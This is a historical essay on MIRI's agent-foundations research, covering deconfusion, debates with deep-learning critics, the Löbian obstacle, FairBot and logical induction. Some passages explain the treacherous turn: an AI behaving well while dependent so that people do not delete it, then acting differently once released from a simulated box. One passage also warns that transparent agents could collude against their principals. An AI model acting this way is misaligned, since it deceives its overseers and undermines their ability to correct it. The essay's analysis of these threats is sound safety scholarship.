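Kaj Sotala made a similar objection when readers discussed the MIRI post on LessWrong. Soares had told another commenter that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because you can always leave it unused. Sotala replied that it can still lead researchers to focus on the wrong thing. AIXI has enough computing power to use a single, complete model of the world, so it makes sense to ask what happens when that model no longer contains atoms. A real machine would have to switch between rough and detailed models as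 needed, and its designers would have to keep the concept of carbon consistent across them. Sotala expected that experiments in machine learning were the best way to solve this problem and that anyone building general AI would have to solve it, in which case the diamond problem would not be neglected for long.

He seems to have been about half right. Large neural networks can now discuss a diamond as a gemstone or as a lattice of carbon atoms, and nobody had to formalize multi-level models first. But this progress did not automatically solve the separate problem of making a system reliably pursue a goal defined using one of its internal concepts.

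### Chess, probability and computation

The diamond example relies on an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that there was a person inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent can do as he likes.

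Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess answers Poe. A machine can list every legal move, every reply to each of them, and so on until every possible game has ended. It scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then works backward, assuming that each player picks their best move. If the opponent has one reply to move A that wins for him and another that loses, he will choose the winning one, so A is worth −1. If every reply to move B leads to a draw, B is worth 0, and the machine plays B. The machine can play against an opponent who moves freely because it has considered every move he could make.

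No computer can search the whole tree, and Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 47 years after Shannon's paper. MIRI argued that Poe could not even have started on a practical program, because he did not have the idea of a search tree. *Unbounded analysis* adds that Deep Blue's code would have explained the idea to him poorly, because it was much more complicated than Shannon's outline.

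Shannon had several advantages over MIRI, however. He knew all the rules of chess, he could study centuries of games by human players, and working computers already existed. His paper described perfect play and then more practical methods, such as searching a smaller tree and counting the pieces at the end of the search. Within a few years, other people wrote chess programs and could see how well the programs played. In 2015, nobody had a superintelligent AI to observe or a complete set of rules for the world it would act in.

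Soares thought probability was a particularly good analogy. People who tried to formalize uncertainty ran into paradoxes for hundreds of years, until Andrey Kolmogorov published firm foundations for the subject in 1933. One well-known paradox, from 1889, concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the two ends of the chord at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. In Kolmogorov's system, you have to specify the possible outcomes and their probabilities before you can ask the question, so the three answers belong to three different questions.

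Kolmogorov's work on the foundations of probability is a good example of what MIRI hoped to do for other concepts. But insurers and astronomers had been using probability successfully for well over a century before he laid those foundations.

The best example of theory coming first is the work of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who described in 1936 what any computer could and could not calculate, years before electronic computers existed. But even they had something to observe, because people already worked as "computers", and Turing based his imaginary machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper.

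The MIRI post's examples are all successes, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted whirlpools in the ether, and his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait spent years classifying knots. The work on knots turned out to be good mathematics but had nothing to do with atoms.

The examples also leave out technologies that worked before anyone could explain them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for over a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory in 1824. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has often come before theory, and claimed only that certain insights must come first when mistakes can put lives at risk. Steam boilers also put lives at risk, and engineers learned a good deal from the ones that exploded, but MIRI did not expect anyone to have the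 chance to learn from a superintelligent AI's failure.

The first nuclear reactor is a better comparison, and neither the agenda nor the post mentions it. Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anybody knew of an element that could sustain one. When Enrico Fermi's team built a reactor in Chicago in 1942, they knew that everything depended on $k$, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 100 generations, the reaction has changed by a factor of

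$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37 \quad\text{if } k=0.99, \qquad 1.01^{100}\approx 2.7 \quad\text{if } k=1.01.$$

So a tiny difference in $k$ decides whether the reaction dies out or grows, and people who did not know this could easily have had an accident. But the team could not calculate $k$ accurately enough from theory, so they measured it on smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction. They then started the full reactor in small steps, comparing the readings with their predictions.

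In this case theory had to come first, because the team needed it to know what to measure, but they also learned a great deal from weaker versions of the dangerous thing. MIRI and its critics disagreed about whether people could learn as much about a strong AI by studying a weak one.

### Deconfusion

In his 2018 post, Soares called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

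Soares used infinity as his example. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides would seem to prove that 8 equals 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor and others later worked out a coherent way to compare infinite collections, and Soares had learned it by age 20, though he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor.

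The confusion was about subtraction. If you remove everything above 8 from the whole numbers starting at 1, you remove infinitely many numbers and eight numbers are left. If you remove the even numbers, you also remove infinitely many, but infinitely many are left. So "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, and you can't cancel infinity from both sides of an equation.

Soares thought something similar had already happened with AI risk. In 1998, he recalled, even serious people said things like "we could just unplug it", or that the economy was already superintelligent. Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could avoid those mistakes by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He believed that machine learning researchers had begun to take the risk seriously only after its advocates stopped talking nonsense about it. This is plausible, but AI also became far more capable in those years,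 which alone would have made more people listen.

Soares's main historical example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams that recorded intuitions he could not formalize. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and expressed those intuitions in what Soares called three lines, although Maxwell's original version was much longer and others condensed it. The example supports the value of Maxwell's mathematics, but Maxwell worked from laboratory results recorded in Faraday's notes, so it is an odd model for an institute that did so few experiments.

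Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* has a similar theme. It is about people who want to land on the Moon but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Their sensible first step is to work out how a cannonball could orbit a perfectly round planet with no atmosphere. This would not get anyone to the Moon, but they shouldn't try to aim a rocket until they can explain the cannonball's path.

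For the same reason, MIRI did not intend engineers to use its results directly. Soares remarked that machine learning researchers were not "running around using logical induction", and were not supposed to. Logical induction was MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares cared that somebody could now write down a sensible method for doing this, when a few years earlier nobody could, even in principle. The particular algorithm did not excite him.

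This makes progress hard to check. People can test whether a practical method works, but if a result has no practical use, its author can always say that it made people less confused. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, admitted that without the concept of deconfusion she would have found MIRI's efforts "mostly inane". Soares conceded that outsiders would have to judge the progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He added that such insights are hard to publish because they usually sound obvious once stated.

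*Unbounded analysis* offers a partial remedy, which is to ask whether you could write the program yet if you had an unlimited computer. Someone whose theory of chess keeps referring to the "ideal goodness" of a move will find, when they try to write the code that calculates it, that they have no idea what to write. With practice, they can discover this at a whiteboard instead. The entry also describes two ways to cheat by accident. One is to simplify away the confusing part, for example by assuming that an AI can exactly simulate a supposedly smarter successor. The other is to put everything confusing into one term of an equation and never specify how to calculate it. In either case, a warning sign is that the paper was very easy to write.

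These are useful checks on whether an idea is precise, but they can't show that it is relevant to real AI. Tait's tables of knots, for example, would have passed them easily. According to the same entry, some errors are also more likely to go unnoticed when nobody can run the code.

Some readers thought MIRI was still confused about basic terms. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) opened the update to discussion on LessWrong, where John Maxwell complained that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the lowest point of a curve, as mathematicians do, and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell supported the goal of deconfusion but thought the two senses had little in common. Soares had distinguished between the search that produces a system and the goals that the system then pursues, as in his example of evolution and birth control. But he had also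 more or less admitted the problem, writing that he could not yet explain "optimization" carefully without some risk of talking nonsense.

### Four ways the research might help

People who defended or attacked this research often had different benefits in mind. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four of them.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Who made it |
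|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about safety problems | Wei Dai, about decision theory |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a precise theory | Several people at MIRI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI that people understand | Abram Demski of MIRI, who thought it possible |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI agent will do | John Wentworth, a safety researcher |

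Precise specification requires only that people can understand and predict at least one advanced AI system, while prediction requires that they can do this for every AI system, including a neural network whose internal reasoning nobody can follow. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in 2006 between designing one bridge that will carry a truck and knowing which of all possible bridges would.

MIRI mainly argued for deconfusion. Rice and Manheim quote Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Bensinger making this argument. They found nobody at MIRI who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to think MIRI had. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, but he did not necessarily claim to be working toward that.

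According to Rice and Manheim, the deconfusion argument, like all the others except incidental utility, treats this research as the most important kind of safety work and holds that nobody can align a smarter-than-human AI without it. Demski called safety work "fairly hopeless" while people were still so confused about agency. But MIRI expected very little of its mathematics to survive in its original form. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that whatever carried over to a safe AI would probably have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that the complicated parts would not carry over.

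Rohin Shah argued that imprecise theories would not help enough, because too many steps separate them from a working system. For example, if each of five steps from theory to practice has an independent 80% chance of holding up, the chance that all five hold up is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A precise theory would avoid this problem, since people can safely build further theories on it, as physicists do. But Shah doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be that precise, and Paul Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy.

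MIRI could reply that a clear idea helps people notice mistakes even if they can't derive anything from it. Soares made roughly this claim in 2017, when he said he expected the research to help in a general way with many kinds of failure, including some nobody had thought of. This is a sensible answer to Shah, but it weakens the claim that safety is impossible without this research. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, pointed out that work on machine learning systems also makes people less confused. MIRI answered in 2018 that even major progress in making such systems more robust would leave them too opaque to align.

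Wei Dai worried that the research might do harm by making AI more capable. Rice and Manheim report that he gave this as a reason for dropping his own research on decision theory, a topic Soares and Fallenstein had included despite similar doubts.

### Objections from deep learning

Jacob Cannell, who expected advanced AI to resemble the brain, made the longest objections in the 2015 discussion. He thought MIRI had inherited an old-fashioned attachment to exact solutions. In his view, modern machine learning was more like computer graphics, where programmers combine many approximations and compare them by experiment, without proving that a new technique is better than an old one.

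Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions. Even AIXI never learns exactly what its environment is like, and he would readily accept a statistical answer. He compared Cannell to someone defending the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied many improvised rules to databases of facts. Their programmers could have said that the world was too complicated for formal analysis, but Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of those rules. Cannell answered that graphical models had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were the first method to replace them almost everywhere. Cannell had the stronger argument about practice, although Pearl's work gave people a much clearer understanding of what causal claims mean.

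Another commenter pointed out that approximation and theory are not opposites, since computer scientists prove plenty of theorems about approximate methods. One example that came up was "probably approximately correct" learning. Suppose a program chooses among $H$ possible rules and picks one that fits all $m$ of its training examples. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time fits all of them with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so the chance that any such rule gets through is at most $H(1-\varepsilon)^m$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

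$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{H}{\delta}.$$

If a learner chooses among a million rules, 1,843 examples are enough for 99% confidence that the chosen rule is wrong at most 1% of the time. One commenter expected researchers to be able to prove similar guarantees for much more advanced learning systems. Another thought this was optimistic, because the standard theory covers only learning from labeled examples and does not cover how a system changes over time. The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and Yudkowsky had criticized statistical guarantees for this in 2013. Still, this theory applied to trained systems, and it was not among the agenda's main topics.

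Cannell also asked why people couldn't test for safety long before an AI became superintelligent. They could start with a population of 100 childlike AIs and keep breeding from the safest designs. Several people replied with what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. While an AI depends on people, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because they may otherwise delete it, so a thousand good results might be little better evidence of safety than one. A commenter also made Yudkowsky's point from 2013 that an AI with few options may behave well only until it has more.

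Cannell's solution was to raise the AIs in a simulated world and keep them from knowing that anything existed outside it. He pointed out that DeepMind's Atari-playing program had never become aware of the world beyond its games. The main reply was that such a simple program would behave much the same anywhere, but a really intelligent AI, once released, would learn whatever the simulation had left out and might then act quite differently.

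These are good reasons not to rely on behavior alone. They don't show that a theory of ideal agents would do better, since researchers could also run experiments on what happens inside a trained network. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, wrote that researchers understood fairly well how they trained networks but not what the networks had learned, and that the second was what mattered for safety. He was pessimistic about experiments as the field then practiced them, but he also thought people would have to deal with the complexity of the learned solutions somehow, and not treat them only as approximations to a simple ideal.

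Soares asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who knew how to build general AI. Soares strongly expected that the programmer could explain how the system came to model the world at several levels, and even show it discovering general relativity. Since nobody in 2015 could explain this, he thought important tools must be missing. He asked whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say that "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell did expect the system to use neural networks, but he thought the programmer would know their circuits in detail and could point to the latest change in the system's goals.

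The people who built the large language models of the 2020s could not have given the answer either man preferred, and the one about the big neural net would have been much closer to the truth. Another participant in the same discussion wrote that nobody sincerely believed deep neural networks were about to produce a superintelligence. In 2025, a reader called this "deeply ironic".

Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI had written in 2014 that people might build a superintelligent system from heuristics they did not understand, and would then be unlikely to align it. The success of deep learning therefore gave MIRI more reason to worry, but no way to apply its theorems to the networks other people were training.

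## 2013 to 2016: two results worked through

MIRI argued that some basic questions about reliable reasoning had no answer even in theory, and two of its results show what it counted as progress. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle for any machine that uses proofs to approve its own successors. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

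### A machine that approves its successor

In a hypothetical example, a machine controls the gates of a dam above a town. It opens a gate only when it has proved that the town will stay dry. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms, $T$, which covers arithmetic and the workings of the dam. The machine then designs a faster successor that will take over the gates and follow the same rule. Its rule lets it switch the successor on only if it can prove that the town will stay dry afterwards.

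The old machine can't check in advance everything the successor will do, because the successor is built to find proofs that the old machine has not found. So the old machine has to show that anything the successor does under the rule will be safe.

Write $S(g)$ for "opening gate $g$ is safe" and $\Box S(g)$ for "there is a proof of $S(g)$ from $T$". $S(g)$ is a claim about water, while $\Box S(g)$ is a claim about which strings of symbols follow from the axioms. $T$ can express both, because logicians can code proofs as numbers. The old machine would like to argue as follows:

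1. If the successor opens gate $g$, it has found a proof that this is safe, so $\Box S(g)$. (The old machine can confirm this by reading the successor's code.)
2. If there is a proof from $T$ that opening $g$ is safe, then opening $g$ is safe. In symbols, $\Box S(g) \to S(g)$.
3. Therefore, if the successor opens gate $g$, opening it is safe.

Step 2 looks harmless, since the old machine has relied on $T$ all along. But the machine has to prove step 2 from $T$, and a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out in general. For any statement $\varphi$,

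$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". So $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and add to $T$ the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged system proves that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$, because if it had one, $\varphi$ would be true. But if $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$, then adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since "$\varphi$ is false" contradicts $T$, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

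Suppose that opening gate 7 would flood the town. If $T$ could prove step 2 for every gate, by Löb's theorem it could prove every gate safe to open, including gate 7. So if $T$ proves only true things, it can't prove step 2 for gate 7, and the old machine can't complete its argument. The old machine can prove step 2 for gates it has already proved safe, but for those gates it doesn't need to rely on the successor. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

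Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve a successor with a similar design to its own, because the design then repeats like tiles on a floor.

### Weaker and weaker successors

The machine can still trust a system weaker than its own. Let $T_0$ be the original axioms, and let $T_1$ be the same axioms plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. A machine that uses $T_1$ can approve a successor that uses $T_0$, because step 2 is an axiom of $T_1$. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, since $T_1$ includes this assumption only about $T_0$ and not about itself. In the same way, a machine that uses $T_2$ can approve a successor that uses $T_1$, and one that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$.

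But each machine has to give its successor a system at least one step below its own. A machine that starts with $T_3$ can have a line of three successors, and the last of them, which uses $T_0$, can't approve another. Starting with $T_{1,000,000}$ allows a million rewrites before the line ends. Each successor may think faster than the one before, but it can't prove some things its predecessor could, even though the machine is supposed to be improving itself.

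One way around this problem is to have the successor find proofs but not act on them. It hands each proof to the old machine, which checks it and opens the gate itself. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) recommends a restriction of this kind. For a machine that edits its own code, this could mean limiting which parts it can rewrite. The drawback is that the part that checks and acts never improves.

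The same paper describes two constructions in which each agent in an endless line can prove that it is right to activate the next, without the strength of their proof systems ever falling below a set level. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the agents do not all use the same system. Yudkowsky noticed another way that endless trust can go wrong, which he called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. The machine proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. The successor proves the same thing about its own successor and also waits, and so on, so the button is never pressed.

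Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered their ways around the obstacle only partial solutions. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions using probabilities, as any real machine would have to.

### When the obstacle matters

Löb's theorem is a fact about formal proof, so it creates a safety problem only for an AI that rewrites its own reasoning, including the part that approves rewrites, and requires a proof for each rewrite. The AI also has to do this very often without a person checking, as Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to do. Proof seems necessary because even a small risk in each rewrite adds up over many rewrites.

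If any of these assumptions fails, the obstacle matters much less. People install software updates after testing them, and Löb's theorem does not stop an AI from doing the same. The obstacle also matters less if the AI never rewrites its own learning process. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about a later research program on tiling agents, thought the obstacle was important for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but would have been more excited about research that assumed a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. That assumption is closer to ordinary deep learning, where people choose the training algorithm and only the network's weights change.

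Yudkowsky had already conceded in 2013 that the obstacle might not affect real AI. The result was mainly valuable for correcting the plausible idea that a self-improving AI could stay safe by proving each new version safe. In its most straightforward form, this plan fails even if the AI has unlimited computing power and a perfect description of the world. The mistake was to confuse having a proof with knowing that one exists. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's contribution was to apply a theorem logicians already knew, showing exactly where that difference mattered.

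### Later attempts at self-trust

Several later projects tried to make self-trust possible by replacing formal proof with something looser. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models an agent that never believes a contradiction and has strong evidence for its beliefs, but doesn't always know what it knows. Löb's theorem is not derivable in this logic. The standard derivation requires that whenever a system like $T$ proves something, it can also prove that it has done so, and the new logic does not assume this about belief. That may well be a more realistic description of people. But it doesn't help a machine that requires proofs in arithmetic, because arithmetic has the property the derivation needs, and the designer can't remove it.

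*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a "heuristic estimator", which would revise its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. If such an estimator trusted itself, it would change its estimate on learning that a good argument for some conclusion exists, even before it saw the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this. But the paper adds that nobody could really investigate the idea without a much clearer picture of how an estimator might work.

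People are still working on tiling. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of undated research notes, extends a 2025 result to an agent that can only estimate which action its later self will judge best. According to the notes, an error in this estimate carries through to the final guarantee without growing. This is encouraging but does not show that such an agent would tile, since the error would also have to shrink to zero as the agent learned.

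Programs that rewrite themselves now exist, and they avoid the obstacle by not proving anything. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, studies AI coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this type kept the versions that scored best on programming tests, on the assumption that these would also produce the best descendants. Wang and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. For example, a version that scores 45% might lead to descendants that score 60%, while a version that scores 50% leads to no improvement. The researchers therefore propose a measure inspired by the biological concept of a clade, which is an ancestor together with all its descendants.

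So tests have replaced the proof requirement at the center of Schmidhuber's 2003 design, even in a paper that presents its system as an approximation of that design. The paper is also relevant to MIRI's worry, because it shows that a program's current performance can be a poor guide to what its successors will be like. But the researchers learned this by running the programs, and they measured programming skill, not whether successors kept the same goal.

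### Using Löb's theorem to cooperate

Löb's theorem had created an obstacle for MIRI's researchers, but it also had a use they had not been looking for. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so two rational players who can't see into each other's minds both defect and get 1 point each.

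The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to bring mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) starts with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each, but adding a single space to the code of one would make both defect. FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if and only if it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

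Two FairBots cooperate with each other instead of waiting forever. To see why, let $\varphi$ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If $\varphi$ has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, making $\varphi$ true. This can be proved from the code, so arithmetic proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves $\varphi$, and both programs cooperate. FairBot also can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as arithmetic proves only true things about programs. The six people who proved this included Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Bárász and Christiano, the four participants in MIRI's first research workshop.

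A program that reasons this way about its own choices can also make the wrong choice. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs of what it would gain from each, and takes the option with the higher proven gain. Let $\varphi$ be "taking the $5 gains $5, and if the program takes the $10, it gains nothing". If the program finds a proof of $\varphi$, it takes the $5. It then never takes the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement whose first half is false counts as true. So if $\varphi$ has a proof, $\varphi$ is true, and by Löb's theorem $\varphi$ does have a proof. A program that finds this proof before a better one will take the $5. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes "spurious proofs" like this as a risk for agents that act in line with a proof about their own next action. It also describes a different trap, the "troll bridge",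 for agents that may act against such a proof.

Researchers have kept working on FairBot for longer than on most of MIRI's mathematics. The original version searches through infinitely many proofs, so it may never stop. Critch designed one that considers only proofs up to a fixed length $k$, and showed that two copies cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Levine reports that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer in Lean 4, a language for formal proofs, and written an automated system that produces the proofs for pairs of programs. He lists the size of $k$ needed in a standard proof system as an open problem. Others prefer programs that simulate their opponents, an approach that may be more robust and is easier to understand.

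Levine thinks these games are a natural model for AI agents that do business with each other, though he warns that agents transparent to each other could also collude against the people they work for. But FairBot needs an opponent whose behavior it can prove things about. Levine says that current training methods produce systems whose thinking even their engineers often can't follow. Access to all of a neural network's billions of parameters is not enough to prove that the network will cooperate.

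### Uncertainty about mathematics

A proof search either succeeds or fails, but people usually have to make decisions about hard calculations before anyone has a proof. Ordinary probability theory can't describe what they know at that stage, because it requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, it follows from arithmetic, so $1+1=2$ implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of $\varphi$ as of $1+1=2$. If $\varphi$ is false, the perfect reasoner must be just as sure that it is false. In both cases, the theory doesn't allow someone who hasn't done the calculation to be unsure. I. J. Good, who later predicted an intelligence explosion, recognized the problem in 1950.

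Slides for a talk on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ten-sided die and the square root of 10. Thinking longer about an unseen die doesn't change the 10% chance that it landed on 7. After a minute's thought, you might also give a 10% chance that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7, but that should fall to perhaps 1% after a day's work and eventually to zero, because the digit isn't a 7.

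Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 requirements that philosophers and mathematicians had suggested for good reasoning of this sort. For instance, a good reasoner should be well calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims it considers 80% likely are true, and it should avoid certainty without proof. The team designed their method to satisfy only two of the 17, that a computer can carry it out and that nobody can reliably win bets against it, and then showed that ten others follow.

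### A market in sentences

The method treats probabilities as prices, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Every mathematical sentence has a stock that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner announces a price for every stock and has to buy or sell at that price. A slow "deductive process" also releases new theorems each day.

The traders are computer programs. On day $n$, a trader looks at the prices so far and decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to work out its strategy grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.

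Suppose that mathematicians can prove that at least one of two sentences, $A$ and $B$, is true, but can't prove either of them separately. A share of $A$ costs 20 cents and a share of $B$ costs 30 cents. A trader who buys ten shares of each pays $5, and once the theorem is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 whichever sentence is true. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this trade every day.

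Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by valuing its holdings in every way consistent with the theorems released so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

"Logical Induction", by Garrabrant and colleagues, relaxes the standard betting argument for probability theory. Under the usual rules, a bookmaker can win money from anyone who doesn't know a mathematical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only someone who knew all of mathematics would be safe. The paper requires protection only against betting strategies that a computer can work out in a reasonable time.

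### A distant digit of π

Now suppose that each day brings a new claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, and that the digit is always too far along for any efficient trader to calculate by that day. Assume also that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no efficient method can pick out days when a 7 is more likely.

If the market prices each new claim at 30 cents, a trader can start with $1 and sell the stock. With a capital of $W$ dollars, it sells $0.1W$ shares. It gains 30 cents on each share if the digit is not a 7, and loses 70 cents if it is, so its capital becomes either $1.03W$ or $0.93W$. It then waits until somebody has calculated the digit before it bets again. If ten of the first 100 digits it bets on are 7s, its capital is multiplied by

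$$1.03^{90} \times 0.93^{10} \approx 6.9.$$

After 1,000 bets at the same rate, the original dollar has become about $250 million. The trader can never lose more than that dollar and there is no limit to its gains, so it exploits the market. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could do the same by buying. Both strategies fail in the long run only at 10 cents, so a logical inductor's price for each new claim has to approach that price. When somebody later calculates a particular digit, the price of the claim about it goes to $1 or zero.

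If 7s were more common on even-numbered days, some trader would exploit it, and the prices would have to follow the pattern. The conclusion of 10% therefore depends on the digits being as unpredictable as they look. Nobody has proved that they are, or even that a tenth of the digits of π are 7s.

### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also had to show that a computer can find suitable prices, and their proof relies on the ban on sudden jumps. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and every trader should buy. Otherwise it is false and every trader should sell. If traders could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, they would trade at every price. But if a trader's orders change continuously with the price, they must pass through zero between buying and selling, so at some price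 the trader does nothing. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents and stay so close to it that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

The algorithm works through a list of efficient traders, taking more of them into account each day. It gives each one a budget and combines them into a single large trader. It then finds prices at which the large trader can make at most a tiny profit, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the resulting market is a logical inductor for any deductive process.

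A logical inductor also learns to assign high probabilities to theorems long before anyone proves them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. You can confirm it for any one input by running the program, but this takes longer as the inputs get larger. A logical inductor comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim about input $n$ by day $n$, however many days the program would need to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, started to trust the rest.

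The result most closely related to the Löbian obstacle concerns the inductor's trust in its own later beliefs. Very roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

So the inductor's probability for $\varphi$, supposing that it will later consider $\varphi$ more than 95% likely, is at least about 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues stated the exact theorem more carefully, so that the inductor does not have to trust itself about paradoxical sentences like the one about its own price. Replacing proof with probability therefore allows a kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof system. But the theorem only covers trust in the same algorithm after more computation, while the machine at the dam had to trust a new program that would act in its place. The theorem also does not address whether an AI's goals survive a rewrite.

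### A method nobody is meant to run

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, describes the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)". Each day the algorithm simulates a longer list of traders, then finds prices that satisfy their combined demands over a growing collection of sentences. It also cannot prioritize a particular question, so someone who needs one digit has to wait while it works on everything else.

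The guarantees would not be useful even with an enormous computer, because they only cover what happens eventually. You could replace the prices of the first million days with random numbers and the market would still be a logical inductor, since a trader could make only a finite profit in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues give only poor bounds on how soon the good behavior begins and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

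"Logical Induction" claims that its criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about mathematics with limited time. The case for this is strong. Earlier researchers had proposed many requirements, often without knowing whether they were compatible, and a single rule about betting turned out to imply most of them. The criterion also passes Arbital's test of the unlimited computer. These strengths make it a better result than the Löbian obstacle, which mostly showed that a plan would not work.

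The result's contribution to safety is less clear. Better reasoning about mathematics would help any AI, whatever its goals, and a logical inductor doesn't have goals or choose actions. Later researchers added a way to choose actions with the "boundedly rational inductive agent", in which traders bid for the right to make each decision and the highest bidder makes it. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) relates both ideas to a much older family of learning programs, in which the parts of a program bid against each other to control what it does. It interprets the main results about both as exact versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that nobody can consistently beat a market because prices already reflect what traders know.

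Levine found a use for logical induction in games between programs. FairBot learns nothing from an unsuccessful search for a proof, whereas a logical inductor could start by assigning a 60% probability that an unfamiliar program will cooperate, then revise that estimate as it computes. Logical induction is still a precise description of an ideal reasoner, and an engineer building such an agent would have to calculate the 60% some other way.

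## 2016 to 2017: the largest funder reviews the work

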